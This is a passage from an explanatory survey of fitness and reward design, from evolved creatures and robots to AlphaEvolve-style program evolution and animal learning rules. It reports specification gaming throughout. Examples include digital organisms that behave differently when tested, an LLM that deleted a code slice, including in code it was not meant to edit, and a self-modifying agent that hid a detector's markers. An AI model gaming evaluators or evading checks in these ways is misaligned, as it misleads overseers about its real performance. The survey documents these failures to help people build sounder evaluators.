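Fixing a fitness function can also create a new exploit. To get creatures that jumped as high as possible, Krcah, who built on Sims's work, scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that never moved.

Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so that a motionless tower would score nothing. Evolution produced a long pole with heavy blocks at the top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some of these creatures scored nearly ten times as much as earlier ones. Krcah discovered this only when he watched them, because the scores looked like a breakthrough.

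Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. If the program checks which part is lowest at every moment, a tower scores nothing and a toppling pole scores very little, because one end is always near the ground. His jumpers instead exploited an error in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when the corners of two body parts struck each other in a certain way. The score still measured the creature's height correctly, so the fault was in the simulated physics.

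His swimmers exploited another error in the physics. The simulator originally calculated movement with Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. For a part bouncing on a frictionless spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a slow movement with $\omega = 1$ gains about 1% in energy over 100 steps, while a twitch with $\omega = 10$ gains about 170%. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts shot through the water on this free energy. The published version of the simulator uses a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

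Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the robots moved across the floor by vibrating. The team set a larger minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator set the time step.

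### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Evolution can also exploit the way an experimenter runs the trials. In a study of learning, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune scored simulated agents on whether they ate food and avoided poison. They changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that each agent would have to learn during its life which ones to eat. The best agents had almost no connections in their networks and ignored most of their senses. Food and poison always alternated, so an agent could get every choice right by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

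Charles Ofria's experiment had no written fitness function. His digital organisms were programs that copied themselves, and those that copied faster left more descendants. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates without this advantage, so he tried to block every mutation that made copying faster. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent.

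Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had given the organisms the same inputs in every test, and they had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. The system kept them because they appeared not to copy in the test, but in the main environment they copied faster than their ancestors. The organisms didn't need a plan to deceive, because the test deleted every mutant that copied faster during it and left those whose speed depended on inputs the test didn't include.

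Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This slowed the rise but didn't stop it, because some organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then benefit from the task. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This check took place in the main environment, so the organisms had no separate test conditions to respond to.

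Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection can't show how often evolution exploits a faulty score. However, they think such faults are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers.

### How much the designer builds in

A designer could try to prevent exploits by specifying the desired behaviour in detail, but evolution then has less room to find a solution that the designer hasn't thought of. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much prior knowledge of the solution they contain. The examples here apply each class to a robot that has to find a light:

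| Class | Prior knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Match the motor commands of a person who steered the robot |
| Behavioural | High | Face the light and keep moving |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | First avoid walls, then also approach the light |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reach the light, with extra credit for facing it |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Reach the light in an empty room, then in rooms with more walls |
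| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Reach the light before a rival that can block the way |
| Aggregate | Very low | Score 1 for reaching the light by any means |

Behavioural functions measure how the robot acts, and aggregate functions measure only what it has achieved. Nelson and colleagues give an example of a behavioural function from Floreano and Mondada's work in 1996 with the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5 centimetres across. The robot had to drive around a small maze without touching the walls, and its fitness was the average over time of

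$$f = \frac{v_l + v_r}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{|v_l - v_r|}\right)(1 - s)$$

Here $v_l$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the left and right motors, and $s$ is the strongest reading from the proximity sensors. If all three quantities range from 0 to 1, a robot driving straight at full speed in the open scores 1. If it slows one wheel to 0.75 to turn, it scores about 0.44. If it drives straight at a wall at full speed and $s$ is 0.9, it scores 0.1.

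This score is informative at every moment, even for a controller that can hardly drive. After 50 generations, the best controller could drive around indefinitely without hitting the walls or getting stuck. But the designers had already decided that a good robot drives fast, straight and away from walls, and evolution mainly found a controller that did so.

An aggregate function doesn't specify how to do the task, but it may fail to distinguish between early candidates. Suppose a robot has to carry objects to a nest, and its fitness is the number of objects there at the end. A random controller will almost certainly deliver none. When every candidate scores 0, the scores provide no basis for selection. This is called the bootstrap problem. In the studies that Nelson and colleagues surveyed, populations typically had 20 to 100 members and needed 20 to 300 generations, which allows at most about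 30,000 trials. If one random controller in a million delivered an object, 30,000 random trials would have only about a 3% chance of including a successful one.

Staged fitness functions, the evolutionary counterpart of shaping, solve this problem by starting with an easier task. In functional incremental evolution, the designer changes the scoring once the population has mastered a simple skill. In environmental incremental evolution, the scoring stays the same while the environment becomes more difficult. Both can get evolution started, but the designer's choice of stages determines much of the path it takes. Unlike potential-based shaping, staged fitness doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

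Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored function until the robots occasionally succeed, then scoring only success or failure and having the robots compete with one another. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* recommends keeping several scores separate instead of adding them up. A population could then keep both a robot that explores well but hasn't yet found the light and one that has found it by a clumsy route. The paper argues that additional objectives can guide the early stages of evolution and keep the population from settling too soon on a mediocre solution.

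By 2008, the most complex behaviours researchers had evolved combined three or four simpler ones, such as finding, picking up and depositing an object. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, so the survey's evidence comes mostly from successful ones. The survey is therefore a better guide to which functions can work than to how reliably they do.

### Scores that lead away from the goal

A search may never find the right behaviour, even if that behaviour has the highest possible score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when following the fitness score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time. They compare such a problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you must first push them together, which seems to make things worse.

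The main test used a simulated robot in two mazes. A neural network controlled the robot using six distance sensors and four sensors that gave the direction of the goal. Fitness depended on how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal, and in the harder one the correct route passed through places with much lower fitness.

Suppose the robot starts 10 metres from the goal, a dead end leads to within 2 metres of it, and the correct route first leads to a point 12 metres from it. A controller that enters the dead end scores well, while one that completes the first part of the correct route scores lower than one that never moves. Selection removes the more promising controller, even though a robot that reached the goal would score highest.

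A designer with a map could measure distance along the corridors instead of through the walls, so that the score would rise all the way along the correct route. But this requires already knowing the route. Staged fitness has the same drawback, because the designer has to identify the intermediate steps in advance.

Stanley had seen how unpredictable those steps can be on Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. While he was breeding variations on an alien face, its eyes moved down until they looked like wheels, and a few more choices produced a recognisable car. Someone trying to breed a car would be unlikely to start with an alien face.

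This led him to the idea of novelty search, which he and Lehman developed into an algorithm. It ignores distance from the goal and scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already found. The designer chooses a way to describe behaviour, such as the robot's final position. The novelty of candidate $x$ is then its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

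$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The neighbours $\mu_i$ come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. With $k = 3$, a robot that ends up in a dead end, 0.1 metres from each of its three nearest neighbours, scores 0.1. One that stops in an unexplored corridor, with neighbours 2, 3 and 4 metres away, scores 3. Once the dead end is crowded, the search favours robots that go elsewhere, including those on the first part of the correct route. The program still checks whether any robot has reached the goal, and stops when one has.

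Lehman and Stanley's other test was a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. If fitness is distance travelled, evolution may perfect a long forward fall, which is hard to turn into a step. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling at first, but once it has found the common ones, a robot that stays up a little longer is more likely to do something new.

Lehman and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, in both tests and changed only what it selected for. NEAT starts with small neural networks and gradually adds units and connections, so it tends to produce simple behaviours before complex ones. Novelty search found successful maze controllers in significantly fewer trials than fitness-based search, and its walkers travelled significantly further. But they had designed the mazes to be deceptive, so the maze result doesn't show that novelty is a better guide in general.

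### When novelty is a poor guide

Novelty search works only if the number of meaningfully different behaviours is manageable. In a walled maze, thousands of different networks may end up in the same place, so they count as one behaviour. Lehman and Stanley say the method suits deceptive problems where behaviour is easy to describe and the task limits what can happen.

Removing the outer walls takes away that limit. If the robot's final position is recorded to the nearest metre, a closed maze of 10 by 10 metres allows about 100 possible behaviours. An open plain where the robot can travel 50 metres in any direction allows nearly 8,000, and most of them don't help it reach the goal. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project, tested mazes without outer boundaries and found that rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal was more efficient than rewarding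 either alone.

Novelty search also helps little when fitness already guides the search well. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, another student project, fitness-based search beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment. Neither project is strong evidence, but the second shows that Lehman and Stanley's walking result may not hold for other versions of the task.

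The designer also has to choose which differences in behaviour count as novel. If novelty depended on the robot's final direction instead of its position, the search could fill its archive with robots that spin on the spot. In novelty search, the designer therefore puts part of their knowledge into the description of behaviour instead of the fitness function.

### Keeping the best of each type

MAP-Elites, another evolutionary algorithm, uses both a description of behaviour and a fitness score. The designer divides the possible behaviours into cells, and the program stores the fittest candidate it has found for each one. It repeatedly varies stored candidates and tests the results. It keeps a new candidate if the matching cell is empty or if the new candidate scores higher than the one stored there, which it then replaces. A slow but unusual candidate can survive because it competes only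 with candidates in the same cell.

Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites in 2015 to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They described each gait by the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and scored it by speed. If each share has five levels, the map of gaits has $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. The program filled this map in simulation. When the real robot later broke a leg or lost a motor, it used the map to choose gaits to try, and in under two minutes it found one that worked. An ordinary search would have supplied only the fastest gait for an undamaged robot, which might depend on the broken leg.

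The team expected the cell for walking with all six feet off the ground throughout to stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run, so the feet touching the ground before the flip didn't count. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution because the team wanted to know how the robot could move without using its feet.

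Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around. The program found a fast sweeping movement that struck the box and wedged it between the fingers, so the arm could again carry it to a wide range of positions.

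Storing many types of solution also gives the designer alternatives if one turns out to be an exploit. If a map for walking creatures separated tall bodies from short ones, the falling columns would fill only the cells for tall bodies. This only helps if the exploit is confined to a few cells. An error that gave free energy to any twitching body could put an exploit in every cell.

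## Scoring functions for evolved programs

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs. It uses much the same loop that Sims used to evolve his creatures, except that a language model makes the mutations by editing code. The fitness function is a program called the evaluator, which runs each candidate and returns its score. The user normally writes the evaluator and so determines, sometimes unintentionally, what counts as a solution.

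### What the user writes

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that a user gives AlphaEvolve: a description of the problem in words, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. In each round, the language model proposes changes to some of the better programs so far. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied the system to 67 mathematical problems. Most of them require finding an object, such as a graph or an arrangement of points, that meets certain conditions and maximizes or minimizes some quantity. The team usually evolved programs that search for the object rather than write it down directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the quality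 of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects.

### One inequality and its evaluator

One of the 67 problems concerns functions $f$ that are never negative. To compute the autocorrelation of $f$ at a shift $t$, we multiply $f(x)$ by $f(t-x)$ and integrate over $x$. The problem is to find the largest constant $C$ for which every such function satisfies

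$$\max_{-1/2 \le t \le 1/2} \int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx \;\ge\; C\left(\int_{-1/4}^{1/4} f(x)\,dx\right)^2$$

Mathematicians already knew that $C$ lies between 1.28 and 1.50992. Any function gives an upper bound, because $C$ can't exceed that function's ratio of peak autocorrelation to squared area. The evaluator only has to compute this ratio and give lower values a better score.

Suppose $f$ consists of $n$ steps of equal width between −1/4 and 1/4, with heights $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The ratio is then

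$$2n\,\frac{\max_k \sum_{i+j=k} h_i h_j}{\left(\sum_i h_i\right)^2}$$

A flat function scores 2. With two steps of heights 2 and 1, the sums in the numerator are 4, 4 and 1, so the score is $4 \times 4/9 \approx 1.78$, which proves $C \le 1.78$. Getting below 1.50992 takes a much less obvious function, and Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to find one was running a small language model many times, for a few dollars in total.

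The formula is exact for step functions. An evaluator that sampled the autocorrelation at a few shifts would pose a different problem. If it sampled only $t = 0$, two steps of heights 1 and 0 would score 0, apparently far better than anything in the literature, although their true ratio is 4. Georgiev and colleagues report a similar flaw in evaluators that checked a condition on a whole function, such as never being negative, only at separate points. The function can go below zero between those points.

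The 100-second time limit also affects which programs score well. A program that needs an hour to find a better function scores no higher than one that would never find it. Early in a run, the limit favours programs that search broadly, and later it favours those that make small adjustments to an already good function.

### Partial credit and tolerances

Another problem is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead of counting how many touch, and the search was faster and more successful. Most small movements leave the count unchanged, so it rarely shows whether a movement helped.

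Partial credit has the same danger here as in reward shaping. A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues was looking for a small set of planes that together slice every edge of a shape. Counting the sliced edges seemed a natural way to score candidates, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is very different from slicing all of them. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, which lets the search pass through incomplete solutions while still ranking complete ones first.

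Tolerances in an evaluator can also let wrong answers pass. Terence Tao, who worked on the 67 problems, described an example in a blog post (copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*). The task was to find a polygon in which every vertex is equidistant from four other vertices, and the first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. If the tolerance is one millionth, eight vertices can pass by forming two clusters of four, each less than a millionth across, because every vertex in one cluster is at nearly the same distance from all four in the other. A designer who anticipates this can prevent it by requiring a minimum spacing between vertices or exact equality.

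### A list with a false length

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician found that a program had defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant.

In Python, `len(x)` calls a method that belongs to the object `x`, and any program can define a new type of object with its own version of that method. Suppose an evaluator rewards a program for each point it places and counts the points with `len`. The program could return an object that holds ten points but whose length method returns 1,000. The program's code would then do part of the scoring, even though the evaluator's code is unchanged. The evaluator can avoid this by copying the points one by one into an ordinary list and counting the points in that list.

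### A policy that deleted nothing

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole history of an exploit, including the code. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model. An eviction policy deletes the data for the tokens that seem least important. The team evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and scored them by the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of tasks with long prompts.

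Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly deleting 88% of the cache. With nothing deleted, the model scored 95.7. The team became suspicious and inspected the tokens, and found that both policies had kept all of them. The line that chose which tokens to keep should have read

`np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The first part of the line lists the positions of all the tokens, with the $k$ highest-scoring ones last, and the slice `[-k:]` takes those $k$. With five tokens and $k = 2$, the first part might return positions 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1, and the slice would keep 3 and 1. The language model had deleted the slice, so the line returned all five positions, and the surrounding software kept every token it was given. The evaluator measured accuracy without checking how many positions the line returned.

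The main patch was one line:

`assert len(kept_indices) == cache_budget`

The evaluator now also requires the positions to be distinct and within the prompt. It treats any answer that breaks either rule as invalid, so a policy can't make up for a violation with high accuracy. The team restored the slice in both evolved policies and tested them again.

| Policy, with 88% of the cache to delete | First reported score | Corrected score |
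|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy, second run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Evolved policy, fourth run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| ChunkKV, an existing hand-designed policy | 69.2 | – |
| FRC, the team's main result | 84.6 | – |

The apparent breakthroughs were therefore no better than an existing method, and one was much worse.

In a longer run, the language model removed the same slice again, this time from code it wasn't supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the part it could edit, but OpenEvolve did not reject edits elsewhere, and its standard prompt didn't mention the markers. By iteration 1,073 the search had found a legitimate policy that scored 90.70 on a second, held-out set of questions. At iteration 1,264 a policy that deleted nothing scored 95.61 on that set and took first place, and the search did not retain the legitimate one. Held-out questions can reveal that a policy has overfitted the first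 set, but they couldn't reveal this failure because a model with its whole cache also answers new questions well.

*Progress over Points* (2025) describes a stronger defence than comments in a file. Its programs train a language model to a given accuracy as fast as possible, and a separate language model evolves these programs and may edit any of their code. When the evaluator runs a program, it replaces the program's training data, test data, sequence length and loss function (the formula that measures the trained model's errors) with its own, so changes to these don't affect the score.

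### Testing an evaluator before a long run

A full AlphaEvolve run can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so a faulty evaluator can waste a lot of time and computation. The interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built lets users first run the starting program and the evaluator on a small scale and look at the resulting scores and pictures. A critique agent, a language model with a list of known exploits, also reviews the setup. Participants' experiments still often produced exploits that the agent had missed, and one participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. According to the log, one typical participant ran a series of short experiments, each with a modified setup, before the first runs that lasted several days.

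In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) gives a mathematician's account of about eleven such runs. They concern a procedure that repeatedly modifies a geometric shape to remove its singular points, where the shape has a corner or crosses itself. Proving that the procedure ends requires a ranking function, a measure of the shape's complexity that keeps falling, though here it may stall for a while. In the first few runs, the evolved functions exploited inputs that changed with time, such as the number of a certain kind of component created so far. A function that subtracts this count from a large number would fall whenever the count rose, but it would give no information about the shape.

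Bérczi then limited the function to features of the current state and required identical inputs to give identical outputs. Whenever a function passed the tests too easily, Bérczi added harder shapes. One function made no errors on 71 test shapes and led to a conjecture, which a counterexample refuted. The next test set had 100 shapes, including the counterexamples, and a new function passed all of them. That function has led to new conjectures, though its perfect score on the 100 shapes does not prove them.

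Held-out data and repeated runs matter more when the score is noisy. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The score was a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks. The researchers used separate prompts for training, for setting the alarm threshold and for the final test, which included different kinds of prompts, such as much longer ones. They also found that a probe's performance varied considerably with its random starting values, so a search that tries thousands of designs and keeps the highest score tends to keep lucky ones. Poudel and colleagues recommend at least three runs with different random seeds before claiming that evolution has found a new kind of policy. They could not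 do this in their longest experiment because two of the three runs stalled.

### How one inflated score takes over

A scoring error can spread through an evolutionary search, because a program that wrongly receives a high score can become the parent of new programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system, Vesper, that keeps five separate populations of up to five programs each and chooses a parent from the top fifth of the scores 70% of the time. In a population of five, the top fifth is one program, so an exploit with an unbeatable score would be the parent of about 70% of that population's new candidates. Vesper also regularly copies the top programs to neighbouring populations, which would spread the exploit further.

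*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., October 2026) found a takeover of this kind after re-running the winning programs from 600 logged searches on five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The best evolved program scored 5.06 times as much as the best program from independent sampling, in which a language model writes each program from scratch, but it scheduled only three of the transactions. In the worst-affected search, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit. Counting only programs that scheduled every transaction reduced the ratio to 1.02.

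Only 3 of the 120 searches on that task ended with such a program having the highest score. But researchers usually run several searches and report the best result. If each search has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, the best result from 40 searches will be an exploit about 64% of the time.

Vesper's remedy is a second agent that reads each candidate's code after the evaluator has scored it. If the agent judges that the program exploits the evaluator, the program can't become a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on a standard problem, fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. These are the results without a further feature that let agents consult a record of past attempts:

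| Model that wrote the programs | Second agent's check | Highest recorded score | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The check kept absurd scores out of the population. With the stronger model, it flagged 7.8% of candidates in this setting and 16.6% when agents could consult the record. It flagged none from the smaller model. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the check improved the search with the stronger model, but the best valid score was the same without it in this setting, and slightly higher without it when agents could consult the record. The check also uses some of the budget, so the stronger model produced 338 candidates with it and 452 without. With only one task and two runs per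 setting, it is unclear whether the check would help on a problem where exploits crowd out good programs more completely.

A mechanical check would have caught the scores in the billions. The total area of the 26 circles can't exceed 1, so the sum of their radii can't exceed $\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 when they looked for the best valid result in the unchecked runs. In the audit by Oved and colleagues, the evaluators for the two mathematical tasks, one of them circle packing, validated the answer itself, and none of the 240 winning programs was an exploit. A second agent is more useful for catching faults that no rule covers yet, but it relies on a language model's judgement, so it can miss real faults or flag valid programs.

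### An agent that removed the evidence of its errors

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, while an outer search keeps and extends successful versions. The agent's language model sometimes wrote text that looked like output from a tool, such as a set of tests, without running the tool. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports an attempt to have the agent reduce this fault in itself.

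To measure how often the model imitated a tool's output, the researchers had the software add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated the output. One version of the agent scored highly on this measure without solving the problem. Its code recorded tool use in a different format, without the text markers, so the detector had nothing to match. Another line of descent made real progress and reached a score of 1.67, partly by removing imitated results from the output.

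As with the false list length, part of the measurement ran inside the code under test. Such gaming was more common when the agent could see the scoring functions. Hiding them makes an exploit harder to find, but a search guided only by scores can still find one by chance, as happened with Sims's falling columns.

### Which problems have an evaluator

On suitable problems, a mechanical evaluator is cheap to run and can score programs continuously and consistently. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right field could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team needed only a day or two for each, often outside their own fields. The method also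 works outside pure mathematics when results can be measured. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found circuits for its quantum processor with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

Part of the success of evolved programs comes from the evaluator and the language model rather than from evolution. With a reliable score, one can also have a model write thousands of programs independently and keep the best. Oved and colleagues let the model read and write the same amount of text under both methods. Evolution outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem. The margins were larger with a different language model.

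The class of suitable problems is narrow, even within mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when a smooth score improves gradually, and they doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need deep new ideas. AlphaEvolve also searches for individual examples, but many theorems are claims about every case. In the autocorrelation problem, for example, one good function lowers the upper limit on $C$, but no single function can raise the lower limit.

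Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that an AI-made discovery in mathematics needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it. Georgiev and colleagues used both in their work on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They scored each program by the size of the sets it built for many prime numbers, and then needed a proof that the pattern held for infinitely many primes. In three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof and a third turned it into a form that a computer could verify. In four dimensions, converting the proof was too hard, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

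In other work, the evaluator is often another language model. *Recipes for Creativity* (2026) applied the same kind of search to cooking recipes, with language models as judges, and concluded that how the judges were designed mattered more than searching longer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that elicit unsafe answers. The search fooled the reward model that graded the answers, so the researchers switched to a judge that compares answers in pairs.

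## Simple animal learning rules as templates

Evolution has tested reward functions in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so some researchers look to animals for designs. A bee's rule for learning about flowers starts with nectar as a given reward, but researchers could also use hunger and thirst as the basis for a formula that defines the reward itself.

### Bees that avoid a gamble

The biologist Leslie Real and colleagues let bumblebees forage on artificial flowers. Every blue flower held 2 microlitres of nectar. A third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest were empty, so both colours gave 2 microlitres on average. The bees still made about 85% of their visits to blue flowers. When the researchers swapped the colours, the bees changed their preference within one to three visits.

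In *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski based a model of this behaviour on VUMmx1, a single neuron in the honeybee brain. It branches throughout the brain and fires when the bee tastes sugar. Making it fire can replace the sugar in training. The neuron also responds to signs that sugar is coming, but not to sugar the bee already expects, so it seems to signal the difference between expected and actual reward.

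In a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection between two neurons changes according to their joint activity. The predictive version makes the change depend on the error in the bee's expectation. Let $w_c$ be the strength of the connection for colour $c$, which stands for the reward the bee expects there. After a visit that gives reward $r$,

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \lambda\,(r - w_c)$$

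The bee then chooses its next flower at random, with better odds for the colour with the higher $w_c$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the model bees made 83% of their visits to the constant blue flowers. After the swap, visits to blue fell to 20% for the model and 23% for the real bees.

At that learning rate, one empty flower lowers an expectation of 2 to 0.2. The bee then avoids the colour, so it rarely finds out that its estimate is too low. An estimate that is too high lasts only until the next empty flower, because the bee keeps visiting that colour.

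Suppose constant flowers always give a reward of 0.5, and variable flowers, which are a different colour, give 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. A bee remembers only its last visit to each colour and picks the colour with the higher remembered reward nine times out of ten. If its last variable flower was full, there is a 45% chance that the next visit will replace that memory with an empty flower. If the last one was empty, the chance of replacing that memory with a full flower is only 5%. In the long run, the bee therefore remembers the variable colour as empty 90% of the time and makes 82% of its visits to the constant colour.

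The model of Montague and colleagues also had another possible source of caution. Its reward rose less and less steeply with the amount of nectar, so 6 microlitres counted for less than three times as much as 2. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, removed this feature and let artificial evolution choose the learning rule. Each simulated bee had 28 genes, which set the initial connections of a small network and the numbers $A$ to $D$ and $\eta$ in a general rule:

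$$\Delta w = \eta\,(A\,v\,p + B\,v + C\,p + D)$$

Here $v$ is the activity of the neuron before the connection and $p$ is the activity of the neuron after it. Fitness was the average nectar gathered over 100 flights. One colour of flower always gave 0.7 microlitres, and the other gave 1 microlitre in a fifth of its flowers. The better colour varied between generations and switched once during each bee's life, so a bee couldn't inherit the right preference.

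After 500 generations, five of ten runs had produced bees that learned from reward, and the other five had produced bees that only avoided landing on bare ground. Useful learning needed eight genes to have suitable values at almost the same time, so selection had little to favour until they did. In the successful runs, the learning rule moved a colour's weight towards the nectar received, with a learning rate of about 0.8. The network resembled the one that Montague and colleagues had designed by hand. The number $D$ affected exploration. When it was positive, colours that the bee hadn't visited gradually looked better, so the bee tried them again.

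The evolved bees preferred constant flowers to variable ones with the same average. Bees from a separate experiment did too, although they had evolved with only two colours of flower, which gave a constant 0.8 and 0.3 microlitres. Niv and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, that this kind of learning causes risk aversion at any learning rate above zero, and that higher rates cause more of it. They then used the evolved rule to control a Khepera, the small wheeled robot from the maze experiments. The robot used a camera to forage in an arena lined with "flowers", learned quickly and avoided the variable ones.

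The result means that an agent can avoid risk even if its reward function is risk-neutral, and it may collect less reward as a result. If the variable flowers in the example above gave 1.5 half the time, their average would be 0.75, but the bee would make the same choices as before and collect only about 0.55 per visit. Real bees are less rigid and visit both colours equally once the variable one gives enough on average. A high learning rate suits a meadow where the best flower keeps changing, but in a stable environment it discards useful experience.

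It is also uncertain whether real bees avoid risk for this reason. *Why are bumble bees risk-sensitive foragers?* (Cartar and Dill, 1989) discusses two other explanations, that bees maximise their net rate of energy gain and that they minimise the chance of running short of energy. Montague still works on honeybees and is interested in measuring their brain chemicals in real time (Virginia Tech, *What can honey bee brain chemistry teach us about human learning?*, 2026).

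### Imprinting from a crude detector

The bee's rule relies on an inborn sense of sweetness. A newly hatched chick has a harder problem, because it must follow its own mother and its genes can't encode her individual appearance. They can encode a crude detector for something like a large object moving nearby. In a nest, that object is nearly always the mother, so the chick learns to recognise her.

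As a procedure, imprinting might work as follows:

1. For a limited time after hatching, the innate detector produces a signal $d$ whenever something roughly suitable is in view.
2. The learning part of the brain forms its own features $z_1, z_2, \dots$ of what the chick sees, one of which comes to respond to the mother.
3. The brain selects the feature that best matches the detector, $j^* = \arg\max_j \text{corr}(z_j, d)$.
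4. The selected feature replaces the detector as the guide to what the chick should follow.

The learned feature can be more accurate than the detector that selected it. Suppose the mother is in view in 50 of 100 glimpses. The detector responds to her in 45 of them and to a swaying branch in five of the other 50. A feature for the mother agrees with the detector in 90 of the 100 glimpses, and a feature for the branch agrees in 55. Once the chick relies on the mother feature instead of the detector, it also recognises her in the five glimpses that the detector missed, and it ignores the branch.

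A proposal called correlation-guided proxy matching would start an AI's concern for people in a similar way. A capable AI presumably has some internal concept of a person, but its designers can't write that concept down or easily find it among millions of others. They could instead write a simple detector for faces or voices, find the learned concept that best matches it, and base the reward on that concept.

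The detector can pick the wrong object. Goslings that hatched in Konrad Lorenz's presence followed him instead of a goose. An AI might make a subtler error. Suppose 500 of 1,000 training scenes contain a person, another 100 contain only a picture of a face, and the detector responds to all 600. The concept "person" agrees with the detector in 900 scenes, while "face, real or pictured" agrees in all 1,000, so the procedure selects the face concept. An AI that cares about faces might then protect a portrait as much as a person.

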